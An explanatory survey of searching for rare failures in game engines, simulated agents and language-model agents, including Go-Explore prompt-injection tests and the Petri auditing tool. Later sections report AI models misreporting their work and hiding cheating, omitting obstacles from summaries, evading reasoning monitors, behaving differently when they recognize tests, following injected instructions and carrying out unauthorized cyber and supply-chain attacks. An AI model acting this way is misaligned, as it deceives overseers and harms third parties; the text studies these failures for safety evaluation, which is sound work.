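With an exact solver, the tester doesn't need to rely on any program's estimates. For chess, *endgame tablebases* list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to check Leela on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces, counting a move as a mistake only if it changed the result of the game. The network alone made mistakes in about 47,600 positions, or 0.23 percent. With 400 visits, it made mistakes in 714, or about one in 29,000.

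The mistakes made without search weren't always subtle. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) also tested Stockfish, a leading chess program with a much simpler network. In endings where White has a queen and a rook against a single pawn, 87 percent of the Stockfish network's errors came when White was attacking the pawn.

Search works well in small endgames because the important lines are short. In a harder chess puzzle described in *Chess AI* (2021), Leela examined 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate. It spent 92.5 percent of the search on one first move. Its network had rated that move about twice as likely to be best as the check it neglected.

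KataGo makes errors of this kind too, at search settings where it is superhuman. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) checked KataGo's moves with a solver for Go endgames in which safe stones divide the board into separate small fights. The solver works out each fight completely and combines the results. On 22 textbook problems that White can win by half a point, most with only one or two winning moves, KataGo with 100 visits chose a winning move 73.6 percent of the time. With more search, its success rate first rose and then fell. In one problem, nearly all the search beyond 25,600 visits went to a losing move. In another, KataGo found a winning move with a small search and abandoned it during a longer one.

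Husna and Müller then had KataGo play against the solver, starting from a larger and easier set of won endgames. With 500 visits, KataGo kept the win in 90.8 percent of them. Its errors lost it the win in the rest, though only because the researchers had chosen where the games began.

#### Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, July 2026) compared play from the normal start with play from arbitrary positions, using small AlphaZero-style agents trained on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses.

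An exact solver can label every Chomp position with a *Grundy number*, the smallest whole number, counting from zero, that does not belong to any position reachable in one move. The poisoned square alone has the number 0. A row of two squares can lead only to that position, so its number is 1. A row of three can lead to positions numbered 0 or 1, so its number is 2. The player to move is losing exactly when the number is 0, so a move from a winning position is correct if it leaves the opponent at 0 and wrong otherwise.

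The researchers compared a standard agent with one also trained on the solver's answers. They measured how often each agent chose a move the solver rated best, first in 60 games of self-play and then in positions reached by random legal moves.

| Game | Agent | Full games | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | Trained with solver | 84.9% | 76.8% |
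| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Standard | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Trained with solver | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Standard | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Trained with solver | 100% | 82.9% |

In Chomp, every wrong move turns a won position into a lost one. The Connect Four solver also ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so some mismatches with it don't change who wins.

The last row is the most informative because it shows errors that did not appear in full games. On the larger Chomp board, the agent trained with the solver made all 793 of its winning moves correctly in full games but failed in 6 of 35 random positions.

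Self-play can preserve mistakes, as it did in the standard agents. In Connect Four, players won from 14.4 percent of the positions that the solver rated as lost, because their opponents also made mistakes. The network then learned from those wins that the positions were good.

These results are weak evidence about superhuman programs. The agents trained on only 7,000 to 14,000 games, compared with tens of millions for KataGo, and Kong and colleagues did not test them against people. The sets of random positions were also small, with 34 to 56 in each.

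### Whether the position can arise in play

Wang and colleagues make two criticisms of Lan and colleagues' method, both about how an edited position could arise in a game. First, KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and in the edited positions those moves imply that KataGo has just chosen to play a pointless move. Second, an attacker who could force KataGo to make a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

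Lan and colleagues' own results support the criticism about history. They found that the network relies heavily on the last move as a sign of where to look. In their first example, White's last real move was at E3, close to the winning point at E1. When they presented that move as the most recent one, even the network without search found E1. When they averaged the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate of the policy attack fell from 84 to 58 percent with one stone and from 100 to 89 percent with up to two. The unrealistic history therefore explains some of the failures, but the attack still succeeded in most games.

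The point about forcing moves matters more to an attacker than to a tester. Lan and colleagues wanted to know whether a program plays sensibly from any legal position, as a person can, and they concede that they could not steer a program into the positions they found. They add stones when the tested program is to move, so to reach the edited position in a game, the program would have to waste its turn, with a pointless stone or a pass, just when it has something important to do. KataGo does sometimes waste moves, as the gift attack showed, but an opponent would need a way to make it do so.

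Without a way to reach the position from the normal start of the game, a failure of this kind sets no lower bound on exploitability, which measures results from that start. If an opponent could reach the position in one game out of a hundred, the error would affect only that game. As long as the judge is right, the failure does prove that a high rating doesn't guarantee sound play in every legal position. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) draw a similar distinction between "champion" mastery, which means winning from the normal starting position, and "expert" mastery, which means playing correctly from any position.

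The Chomp agent seems to be a champion but not an expert, and it may not even be a champion. Its perfect record comes from games against itself, so it faced only replies it would have chosen. A different opponent might lead it into positions where it makes mistakes. Kong and colleagues did not train an adversary to test this.

Many people use KataGo and Leela to analyze games rather than to play against them, and they can enter any position they like. For this use, it hardly matters whether the agent would reach a position in its own play. Leela's rook blunder came from a position that two people had actually reached, and a player who relied on its advice there would have allowed a forced checkmate.

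It is also hard to know in advance that a position cannot be reached in a game. The misjudgments of rings that David Wu had noticed were also errors in isolated positions at first, and they became a way to win only when the cyclic adversary learned to create such rings.

Lan and colleagues suggest training an adversary to exploit the blind spots their search finds. One way would be to start its games at a known failure and gradually move the starting point earlier, as Salimans and Chen did in Montezuma's Revenge. If the adversary could still win from the normal start, the failure would be reachable. Otherwise, the tester would learn how early the adversary can start before the victim's ordinary play prevents it from reaching the failure.

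## Simulated football and control tasks: choosing where an episode starts

In a simulator, a tester can start the agent in almost any situation, such as on a road of a chosen shape, in a particular pose, or in the middle of a football match with every player's position specified. The agent then acts until the episode ends, and the tester sees whether it crashed, fell or conceded a goal. This avoids a difficulty in testing single Go positions, where only a stronger engine or an exact solver could settle whether a move was a mistake.

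Reachability is less of a problem for a car or a robot than for a Go program, because a car can meet a difficult road without an opponent steering it there. If the tester picks starts that the agent could ordinarily meet, every failure could happen in use. Reachability is a problem again in football, because an opponent may have to bring about the difficult position.

There is no evidence that any of the agents in these tests is superhuman. The simulated driver and humanoid rarely failed, but the researchers did not compare them with people. The football agent, TiZero, was the strongest program for its game, but its published matches are all against other programs. The robot models succeeded in over 96 percent of standard trials, but the task was only to pick up a bowl and put it down. The hockey goalkeeper was an ordinary part of a commercial video game.

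### Why random testing misses rare failures

Suppose an agent fails in one episode out of 1,000. The chance that N randomly chosen episodes include no failure is

(1 − 1/1000)<sup>N</sup>.

The chance of seeing no failure is still 37 percent after 1,000 episodes and 13.5 percent after 2,000, and it falls to 5 percent at about 3,000. In general, a tester needs about 3/p episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that has probability p.

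In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. They trained five such agents at DeepMind, and the median one fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the formula, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes to be 95 percent sure of seeing a fall, which is more than the roughly 275,000 episodes used to train the agent. A test of 10,000 episodes would have shown no falls nine times out of ten.

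### Learning from the failures of weaker versions

An obvious remedy is to train a network to predict which starts are dangerous and test those first. But the final agent fails so seldom that it supplies almost no examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues took their examples from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. Training had already produced these records, so they cost nothing extra. The method works as follows:

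1. During training, record each episode's starting conditions, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent's actions contained, and whether the agent failed.
2. Discard the earliest episodes, when the agent was failing very often.
3. Train a small network on the rest to predict the probability of failure.
4. To test the final agent, draw a large batch of ordinary starts at random, and run only the one with the highest predicted probability. Repeat with a new batch until the agent fails.

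The researchers explain why this can work with a simplified model. Suppose the probability that version θ of the agent fails from start x is

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g measures how hard the start is and h how fragile the version is. To choose the most dangerous start for the final agent, the tester needs only g, because h is the same for every start. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it supplies examples for learning g 100 times as fast. The predictor may badly misjudge how often the final agent fails and still put the starts in the right order.

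The method was tested on the humanoid and on a car in a racing simulator. The humanoid started in standing poses taken from another agent's successful episodes, so each start was survivable. The car's starting conditions were randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find one failure, for the median of five agents.

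| How the tester chose starts | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| By the predictor | 5 | 33 |

For the humanoid, random testing would take 77 hours to find a fall. Training the predictor took 70 minutes, and the search then took 6 minutes. For the car, random testing would take 2.7 hours, while training and search together took about 6 minutes.

A simpler method, replaying the starts that had caused failures in training, needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five humanoids, because the agent had learned to handle those poses while still falling from others. The repairs to KataGo also fixed particular weaknesses while leaving others.

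The predictor can also help estimate how often the agent fails. Testing mostly dangerous starts would exaggerate the failure rate, so the method gives less weight to failures from starts it is more likely to test. It draws an ordinary start x and accepts it for testing with probability √f(x). A failure from that start counts 1/√f(x) times, and the total is scaled by the average of √f over ordinary starts. For example, a failure from a start with a 10 percent chance of acceptance counts five times as much as one from a start with a 50 percent chance. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as it never assigns zero to a start that can cause a failure.

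Estimating the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 percent confidence, took 15,000 episodes when the predictor guided the choice of starts, compared with 510,000 with random starts. The method can still go wrong if the predictor wrongly rates a start as very safe. The test will seldom include that start, so a short test will probably underestimate the failure rate.

These estimates also showed that average performance is a poor guide to rare failures. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. Average reward usually rises fairly steadily during training, but the failure rate rose and fell, so the latest version was not reliably the safest. After a long random test, 36 of the 50 versions had never failed, and the tester would have had to pick among them blindly. With the predictor, the tester could choose a version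 more than three times as reliable.

This approach depends on weaker versions failing in ways related to the final agent's failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. That assumption is plausible for balance and steering, where an awkward pose or a sharp bend is hard for every version. It is less plausible for a flaw that gets worse as the agent improves. For example, the Go networks trained by Tseng and colleagues became more vulnerable to the cyclic attack as they got stronger, and most of a weak Go program's losses are probably unrelated to rings of stones.

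### Do old failures predict new ones?

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) check this assumption more directly in *DreamTest*. They studied three simulated agents: one that parks a car, a humanoid that has to stay upright, and a self-driving car that steers from camera images. When they reran recorded starts with the finished agents, many outcomes changed. In the parking task, the finished agent succeeded from 71 starts that had led to failure during training, more than half of all the recorded failures, and failed from 20 that had led to success.

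Individual failures were thus a poor guide to the finished agent, but the overall pattern was still useful. Given one start where the finished agent failed and one where it succeeded, a predictor trained on the old records rated the failing start as more dangerous about 80 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Their predictor, DreamTest, differs from the one in the 2018 work. It doesn't go straight from a start to a probability. It learns a model of how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond, and then runs many simulated episodes inside that model. Each start's score is the average, over these episodes, of

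Σ<sub>t</sub> (probability that the episode ends at step t) × (predicted probability that it has then failed).

Running the episode forward helped most in the driving task, where the outcome depends on a long interaction between the car and the road. It made no clear difference for the humanoid, probably because its starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

Each method could then propose 50 starts to run in the real simulator. On average, the best searches using DreamTest found more new failures than the best searches using older kinds of predictor: 14.5 versus 11.2 in parking, 21.5 versus 17.6 for the humanoid, and 12.2 versus 6.8 in driving. The humanoid difference could be due to chance. Random starts in the parking task found 0.5.

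These agents were much less reliable than the 2018 ones. The finished versions failed on 1.4 to 12.8 percent of the recorded starts, so the experiment does not show that DreamTest would find failures as rare as one in 110,000.

### MADRID: finding where a weaker team does better

A fall is clearly a failure, but a football team can concede a goal without making a mistake, because some situations are nearly hopeless for any team. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the tested team with other teams in the same situation. Its method, MADRID, searches for situations where a different team, usually a weaker one, would have done better.

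The tested team was TiZero, which plays Google Research Football, a simulation of the 11-a-side game. It controls the ten outfield players, and the simulator controls the goalkeeper. Lin, Huang and colleagues (*TiZero*, 2023) trained it for 45 days, mostly by self-play. It won 85 percent of its matches against a pool of other programs and earlier versions of itself, and it led a public ranking with a 95.8 percent win rate.

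#### Regret

MADRID scores a situation by *regret*, the difference between the result that the best possible team could get and the result that TiZero gets. Let θ be a situation, meaning the positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Let V<sub>θ</sub>(A, B) be team A's average result against team B from that situation, counting 1 if A scores first, −1 if B does, and 0 if nobody scores. TiZero's regret is then

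V<sub>θ</sub>(best team, TiZero) − V<sub>θ</sub>(TiZero, TiZero).

TiZero is the opponent in both terms, so the only change is who plays in the first team's place. Nobody has the best possible team, so MADRID uses a *reference policy*, R, instead:

V<sub>θ</sub>(R, TiZero) − V<sub>θ</sub>(TiZero, TiZero).

The best team would do at least as well as R, so the gap between R's average and TiZero's is a lower bound on the true regret, apart from luck in the matches. Suppose R scores in three of four attempts and nobody scores in the fourth, for an average of 0.75. If TiZero scores only once in four attempts from the same situation and never concedes, its average is 0.25 and its regret is at least about 0.5. R can be a worse team overall, since it only has to do better from this one situation.

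The researchers used 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and the game's three built-in opponents (easy, medium and hard).

#### The search

MADRID divides the field into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and keeps a separate grid for each reference policy. Every cell in this archive holds at most one situation. After filling some cells with random situations, the search repeats these steps:

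1. Pick a stored situation and its reference policy.
2. Move the ball and the players by small random amounts.
3. Play the new situation four times with the reference policy and four times with TiZero in its place. Each attempt lasts up to 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match, and stops if either side scores.
4. Calculate the regret, and find the cell for the new ball position.
5. Store the new situation if that cell is empty or holds one with lower regret.

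MADRID compares a situation only with others in the same cell, so a severe failure in front of goal can't displace a smaller one near the halfway line. Go-Explore's archive similarly keeps distinct states, but MADRID edits the states it stores and ranks them by how badly another agent fails in them.

Comparing MADRID with two simpler searches shows which parts of the method matter. One drew random situations and kept no archive, and its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero is better than the reference policies in most situations. The other had an archive with the same cells, scores and storage rule as MADRID's, but filled it only with newly drawn random situations. It did about as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind, so MADRID's later advantage must come from building on situations it had already found. The KataGo experiments include no such comparison.

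#### What TiZero did wrong

In about 90 percent of the situations MADRID collected, the reference policy did better than TiZero, and about 70 percent of the time it scored against TiZero within the 128 steps. Later versions of TiZero exposed larger mistakes than early ones. The highest regret in one of the archives was 1.75 out of a possible 2, which requires that, from the same position, the reference policy almost always scores and TiZero almost always concedes.

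These figures are probably somewhat too high. Each is based on four noisy attempts, and the archive keeps the highest score, so lucky results are more likely to stay in it.

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-scoring situations and sorted TiZero's mistakes into eleven types. Among them were these:

- It passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave the other side a free kick.
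- It shot into its own goal with no opponent forcing it to.
- It shot from narrow angles, where the reference policy first moved toward the center of the goal.
- It kept sprinting while it shot, and missed chances that a reference policy took by slowing down.
- It ran at the goal and shot when a teammate was in a better position to score.
- Its defenders tried to block a slow-moving attacker instead of tackling, and in one case three of them let the attacker walk past and score.
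- Its whole team ran back toward its own goal while one attacker was left alone with the ball near the other.

TiZero had trained from varied positions. Early in its training, Lin and colleagues placed the players and the ball close to the opponent's goal and weakened the opposing players so that TiZero could learn to shoot and pass. It still made some of its worst mistakes near the opponent's goal, where MADRID tended to find higher regret than elsewhere.

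MADRID can place players anywhere on the field, including in arrangements that TiZero would never reach, and it doesn't check whether an opponent could produce them from a kickoff. As with the edited Go positions, the failures are errors of judgment, but they don't yet give an opponent a way to win a match.

### One strong exploit or a varied list

A developer who wants to repair the agent needs to know the different ways it fails, while an attacker needs only one weakness that can be exploited reliably. A search for the strongest attack is badly suited to finding these different failures because, as with KataGo, it tends to stay with the first method that wins.

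Electronic Arts met this problem while testing the goalkeeper in its ice hockey game NHL 26. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking player 20 times with ordinary reinforcement learning. Every run ended with either a snapshot from the left of the goal or a backhand shot from the right. The developers would have had to fix the goalkeeper's weakness to both shots before training was likely to find a third method.

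Their alternative withholds the reward for methods already found. After each attacker finishes training, the program records that attacker's usual type of shot and average shooting position. Later attackers earn nothing for scoring with the same type of shot from within two meters of that position. Ten rounds took 14 hours on a single computer and found both of the earlier methods and eight more. Six of the ten matched exploits that human testers had already discovered.

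Wang and colleagues also ruled out a known attack on KataGo before searching again, but they did it by changing the victim, while the hockey search changes the attacker's reward and leaves the victim as it was. However, the hockey search starts every attempt near the center line rather than choosing unusual positions. A person also has to decide which methods are exploits and which are good hockey.

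The developers warn against using a second search to confirm a repair. Two runs with different random starting weights found partly different methods, so an exploit that fails to reappear may still work. To check a repair, a tester has to try the old exploit again by hand.

A predictor that is good at finding failures can also reduce the variety of failures found, so a raw count can favor the worse search. In the driving task, Xu and colleagues ran a search that made small changes to roads already known to cause crashes. It produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33 of them were exact copies of recorded failures, and the rest were nearly all the same kind of crash. Using the same predictor to rank a new pool of random roads gave fewer failures in total but 12.2 new ones, which fell into about five groups of similar crashes.

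The most capable agents tested in this way so far are general-purpose robot models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on tasks such as picking up the bowl next to a plate. The search changed the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colors, then corrected any scene that no longer matched the instruction. It kept only scenes where the robot both failed and succeeded at least once in four attempts, which ruled out impossible ones.

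Its archive sorted scenes by the activity in the robot's network at the start of each attempt, so two scenes that looked different to a person but produced nearly the same activity would compete for one cell. The baselines were random changes and a search that only maximized failures. For two of the three models, the failure-only search found about as many usable scenes as the archive search, but they clustered around a few arrangements. For the most robust model, π0.5, the archive search found more failures and more varied ones, probably because unusual scenes gave it new places to search from.

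Zhao and colleagues then trained each model further on its own successes in the scenes each search had found. The table shows average success rates over the standard tasks and three sets of difficult scenes kept out of training, one from each search.

| Robot model | Before | After random scenes | After failure-only search | After varied search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52% | 49% | 46% | 56% |
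| OpenVLA-OFT | 61% | 70% | 65% | 79% |
| π0.5 | 67% | 69% | 79% | 81% |

Training on varied scenes helped OpenVLA-OFT most. For π0.5, it had only a small advantage over training on scenes from the failure-only search, and it did worse when tested on those scenes (58 percent against 69). All three models also became slightly worse at the standard tasks. The paper doesn't report a new search against the retrained models, the kind of test that KataGo's repairs failed.

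*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applies the same kind of archive to language models, with prompts instead of football situations.

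## Language-model agents: rewinding conversations and tool use

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as read files, run commands or send email. A program runs the model in a loop. The model receives the text so far and writes a reply, which may include a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model finishes its task or runs out of time. A tester can stop this loop after any turn and try several continuations from the same point.

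### What the tester has to save

For a model that only writes text, the text so far is the complete state. An agent's tools also have a state, which includes files, running programs, inbox messages and sometimes the clock time. The tester has to save all of this along with the conversation. Otherwise the model may read that it has just written a report, look for the file and not find it, and whatever it does next is a response to the tester's mistake.

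Branching from a saved state takes five steps:

1. Stop the agent after a chosen turn. Copy the conversation and take a snapshot of the isolated computer on which the tools run.
2. Restore both copies.
3. Change something under the tester's control, such as the next user message or the result of a tool call, or change nothing and let the model answer again.
4. Run the agent for a few more turns.
5. Have a judge decide whether the agent failed, and save the new state if it seems worth returning to.

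The model's weights don't change during these attempts, and the model has no record of a branch once the tester deletes it from the conversation. The agent is therefore a frozen victim, as KataGo was. The tester can also easily rewrite any earlier line, including the model's own replies. But writing replies for the model may put it in a conversation it would never have entered, much like an unreachable position in Go.

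### Differences from Go

A Go move affects only the board, but an agent's actions can have effects that testers can't undo. For example, restoring an earlier conversation doesn't unsend an email. Testers therefore keep the agent on an isolated computer or use a second model to simulate the results of its tool calls. These precautions matter because, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AI systems in several recent incidents carried out unauthorized cyber activity when instructed only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of these systems attacked real targets outside the test.

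Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same saved state can lead to different replies. A failure that occurs 2 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of appearing at least once in 50 attempts. A report that a tester got a model to misbehave therefore means little without the total number of attempts.

A game of Go ends with a score, but when an agent deletes a file, a judge has to decide whether it disobeyed the user, followed a reasonable reading of unclear instructions, or did what the user wanted. Misjudgments are therefore a much larger source of error here than in the whole-game tests of KataGo.

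Developers replace language models quickly. OpenAI published the system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and GPT-6.2's eleven weeks later. A tester can feed an old conversation to a new model, but the old model wrote the replies in it, so the new one might never have reached that point.

### Go-Explore against GPT-4o-mini

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, adapted the Go-Explore archive to look for *prompt injection*, an attack in which an outsider hides instructions in a file, email or web page and the agent follows them instead of its user's. They tested the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was far behind the leading models when they published in January 2026. They gave it simple tools for files, commands, email and the web, and planted malicious instructions in some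 of the files.

The search restored a saved state, changed the next action, ran it, and stored the result if it was new. Each run lasted between 20 seconds and three minutes. An alarm rule flagged suspicious episodes as *findings*. A finding counted as a *verified attack* only if the agent read text containing an injected instruction, performed a dangerous operation immediately afterward, and succeeded.

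The researchers had to decide which states to treat as the same, a choice that strongly affected Go-Explore's results in Atari games. GPT-4o-mini refused most harmful requests without using any tools. These refusals looked alike when the archive recorded only the agent's actions, so 96 percent of the harmful requests ended up in a single cell. The researchers therefore compared a record of tool names alone with one that also included the tools' inputs and outputs and the latest messages. They ran each version for 90 seconds with five random seeds.

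| Random seed | Findings, tool names only | Findings, fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The fuller record's much higher average comes entirely from seed 42. Without that seed, both versions average exactly 1.75. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that results from a single seed are unreliable and that the averages settled after three or four seeds. They acknowledge that they checked only one ordering of the seeds. That ordering began with the outlier. If seed 42 had come last, the fuller record's average would have been 1.75 after four seeds and 4.6 after the fifth.

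The seed may not be the main cause of the spread. In another test, the researchers ran the same simple search three times with the same seed and got seven findings once and none the other two times. GPT-4o-mini's replies were partly random, so two searches with the same seed could still receive different replies and diverge.

#### Did the reward terms do harm?

The researchers also tried guiding the search with points. A new state earned 10 points, each alarm 5, and a verified attack 100, with more for severe attacks and other signs of progress. When they added this score to the fuller record, findings fell from 16 to 1 and tool calls from 84 to 7. With the score as the only addition, the search made 136 tool calls and produced 18 findings, none of them a verified attack.

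Bhatt and colleagues conclude that reward terms consistently do harm. The fall from 16 findings to 1 is weak evidence for this, because both runs used seed 42, which had given an unusually high result. With the other seeds, the same search without reward terms found between zero and four problems, so a single finding is within its usual range. The 18 false alarms are easier to explain, because the search earned points for alarms whether or not they were real, and this could have steered it toward whatever triggered the alarm rule.

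Combining the fuller record, the reward terms and a bank of prompts aimed at particular tools produced no findings and no tool calls. The researchers suggest several possible causes, such as an archive full of states that the search never revisited, but didn't record enough about the archive to tell which was right.

#### What the 28 runs can support

The main results come from 28 runs with 20 different setups. Ten of these runs, shown in the table above, have counts of findings but not of verified attacks. The other 18 produced 123 findings and 17 verified attacks, so about 86 percent of the findings were false alarms. Bhatt and colleagues put the share at 70 to 90 percent. They report 13 verified attacks in total, but that count leaves out two of the runs in their results.

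Even the verified attacks may include some errors. The rule checks that a dangerous action came right after the injected text, which doesn't prove that the text caused it, especially since some of the tester's own messages asked for dangerous operations. A better check would be to return to a saved state just before the agent read the planted file, remove the malicious instruction and run the agent several times. If it performed the dangerous action just as often, the injection was not the cause. The paper doesn't describe such a comparison.

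In a separate experiment, the researchers ran up to 100 searches in parallel, each lasting 60 seconds and using its own seed. About 20 searches were enough to find four types of attack. Going from 20 to 100 added no new types, although the number of verified attacks kept rising, to 54. When the researchers turned on a filter that blocked suspicious text, they found only one type, however many searches they ran. The planted files contained only certain kinds of instruction, and the alarm rules covered only certain kinds of action, so the searches may have exhausted what this small test could reveal without finding all of GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses.

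None of the experiments isolates the value of saved states. The researchers report no search that started over each time, and their figures for manual testing and random prompting are typical values from other publications, not results on the same agent. They recommend simple records because a version that recorded only tool names found six verified attacks in a single run. But that run lasted 150 seconds with the filter on, while the tests of the fuller record lasted 90 seconds. The study shows that Go-Explore's loop can operate on a tool-using language model and sometimes find real failures. It is too small to show which version of the loop works best, and it provides almost no evidence about models released since.

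### Petri: an auditor that can rewind

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) replaces Go-Explore's fixed rules with a second language model, which decides when to go back and what to try next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the tool as open-source software in October 2025.

An audit begins with a *seed instruction*, a short description of the situation to test (unrelated to a random seed). In Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, a model called the *auditor* converses with the *target*, the model under test, and a third model, the *judge*, scores the conversation on a list of dimensions. The auditor can write the target's standing instructions, send it messages, and invent tools and their results. Anthropic also lists rolling back the conversation among the auditor's actions, which lets the auditor abandon an unproductive line and try a different message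 from an earlier turn. One of the sample seed instructions explicitly encourages the auditor to do this often.

The auditor makes up the tool results, so the target's files and inboxes exist only as text. Removing later turns therefore restores the conversation and the tools to the same earlier point. However, the auditor has to keep an imaginary computer consistent over many turns, and a careless detail may reveal that the situation is artificial.

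#### How rewinding affects what a failure means

A failure reached with many rewinds can be far rarer than it looks from the finished conversation. Suppose the failure requires the target to agree to five requests in a row, and the target agrees to each with probability 1/5. By the earlier arithmetic for saved progress, an auditor that rewinds after every refusal needs about 25 attempts on average, while one that starts over each time needs about 3,125. A judge that reads only the final branch sees five agreements in a row and none of the roughly 20 refusals.

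A failure found by rewinding a conversation still matters where users can rewind too, and many chat products let them edit an earlier message or ask for another reply. Rewinding is less realistic for an agent that acts on a company's real files, because an outsider would get only one attempt before the files changed.

#### What testers have found with it

When Anthropic released Petri, it used the tool to audit 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. The audits elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with human misuse. Anthropic has used Petri in its safety assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

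In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Meridian Labs now develops the tool with AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that version 3.0, released at the same time as the handover, separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seed instructions.

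AISI used Petri to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The scenarios imitated cybersecurity evaluations, and all actions were simulated. AISI turned off the filters that normally block unauthorized cyber activity to see what the model would attempt. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Its attacks included supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software or services it depends on.

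AISI compared models with one another, so its result can't show how much any one feature of Petri contributed. To measure the value of rewinding, a tester would need two sets of audits with the same scenarios, the same auditor and the same number of calls to the target. The auditor could rewind in one set but would have to start over in the other. The tester would then check the failures by hand and compare how many different ones each set found. Without a limit on calls, the rewinding auditor might find more failures just because it got more attempts.

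### When the judge is wrong

When failures are rare, even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 of 10,000 conversations. A judge that catches 95 percent of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones will flag about 48 bad conversations and 498 good ones. More than nine in ten of its alarms are false, even though it classifies 95 percent of all conversations correctly.

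A search that follows the judge's scores can make this worse, because it keeps returning to the highest-scoring conversations, including those the judge scored too high by mistake. The gift adversary against KataGo similarly learned to exploit the scoring at the move limit. Petri's judge applies one rubric to every conversation, which makes scores easier to compare between models, but it could still misapply the rubric in the same way every time.

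People can check a judge by reading a sample of the conversations it scored, without seeing the scores. The sample has to include conversations the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because the flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not missed failures.

Quick human checks can go wrong too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running a cheating benchmark on Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model released that month. The graders flagged some of its solutions. On a first reading, the model's explanations seemed so honest that peralice thought the graders were wrong. On a closer look, peralice found that the graders were right and that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, which hid what the solutions did.

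A judge that relies on an agent's account of its own work can miss problems the agent leaves out. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's report on those two models, which were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. With a record of the files changed and commands run, the judge can check the agent's summary.

### Models that recognize a test

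*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This wasn't a concern for the KataGo researchers, because a Go program tries to win every game, whoever the opponent is. A language model may behave better, worse or just differently when it thinks it is being tested.

Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported more signs of this evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads equal scores as a sign that safety is losing ground.

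Repeating a test doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the model recognizes the test in a share a of the runs, and fails with probability A when it does and U when it doesn't. The measured failure rate approaches

aA + (1 − a)U.

Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of tests as tests, and fails 0.5 percent of those and 5 percent of the others. Its overall failure rate in testing would be 1.4 percent. More attempts would make the estimate of that rate more precise, but if the model never suspects a test in real use, it would fail there 5 percent of the time.

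#### Whether awareness changes behavior

Models can also behave worse when they recognize a test, contrary to the assumption in the example. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests were long tasks in which the agent ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring.

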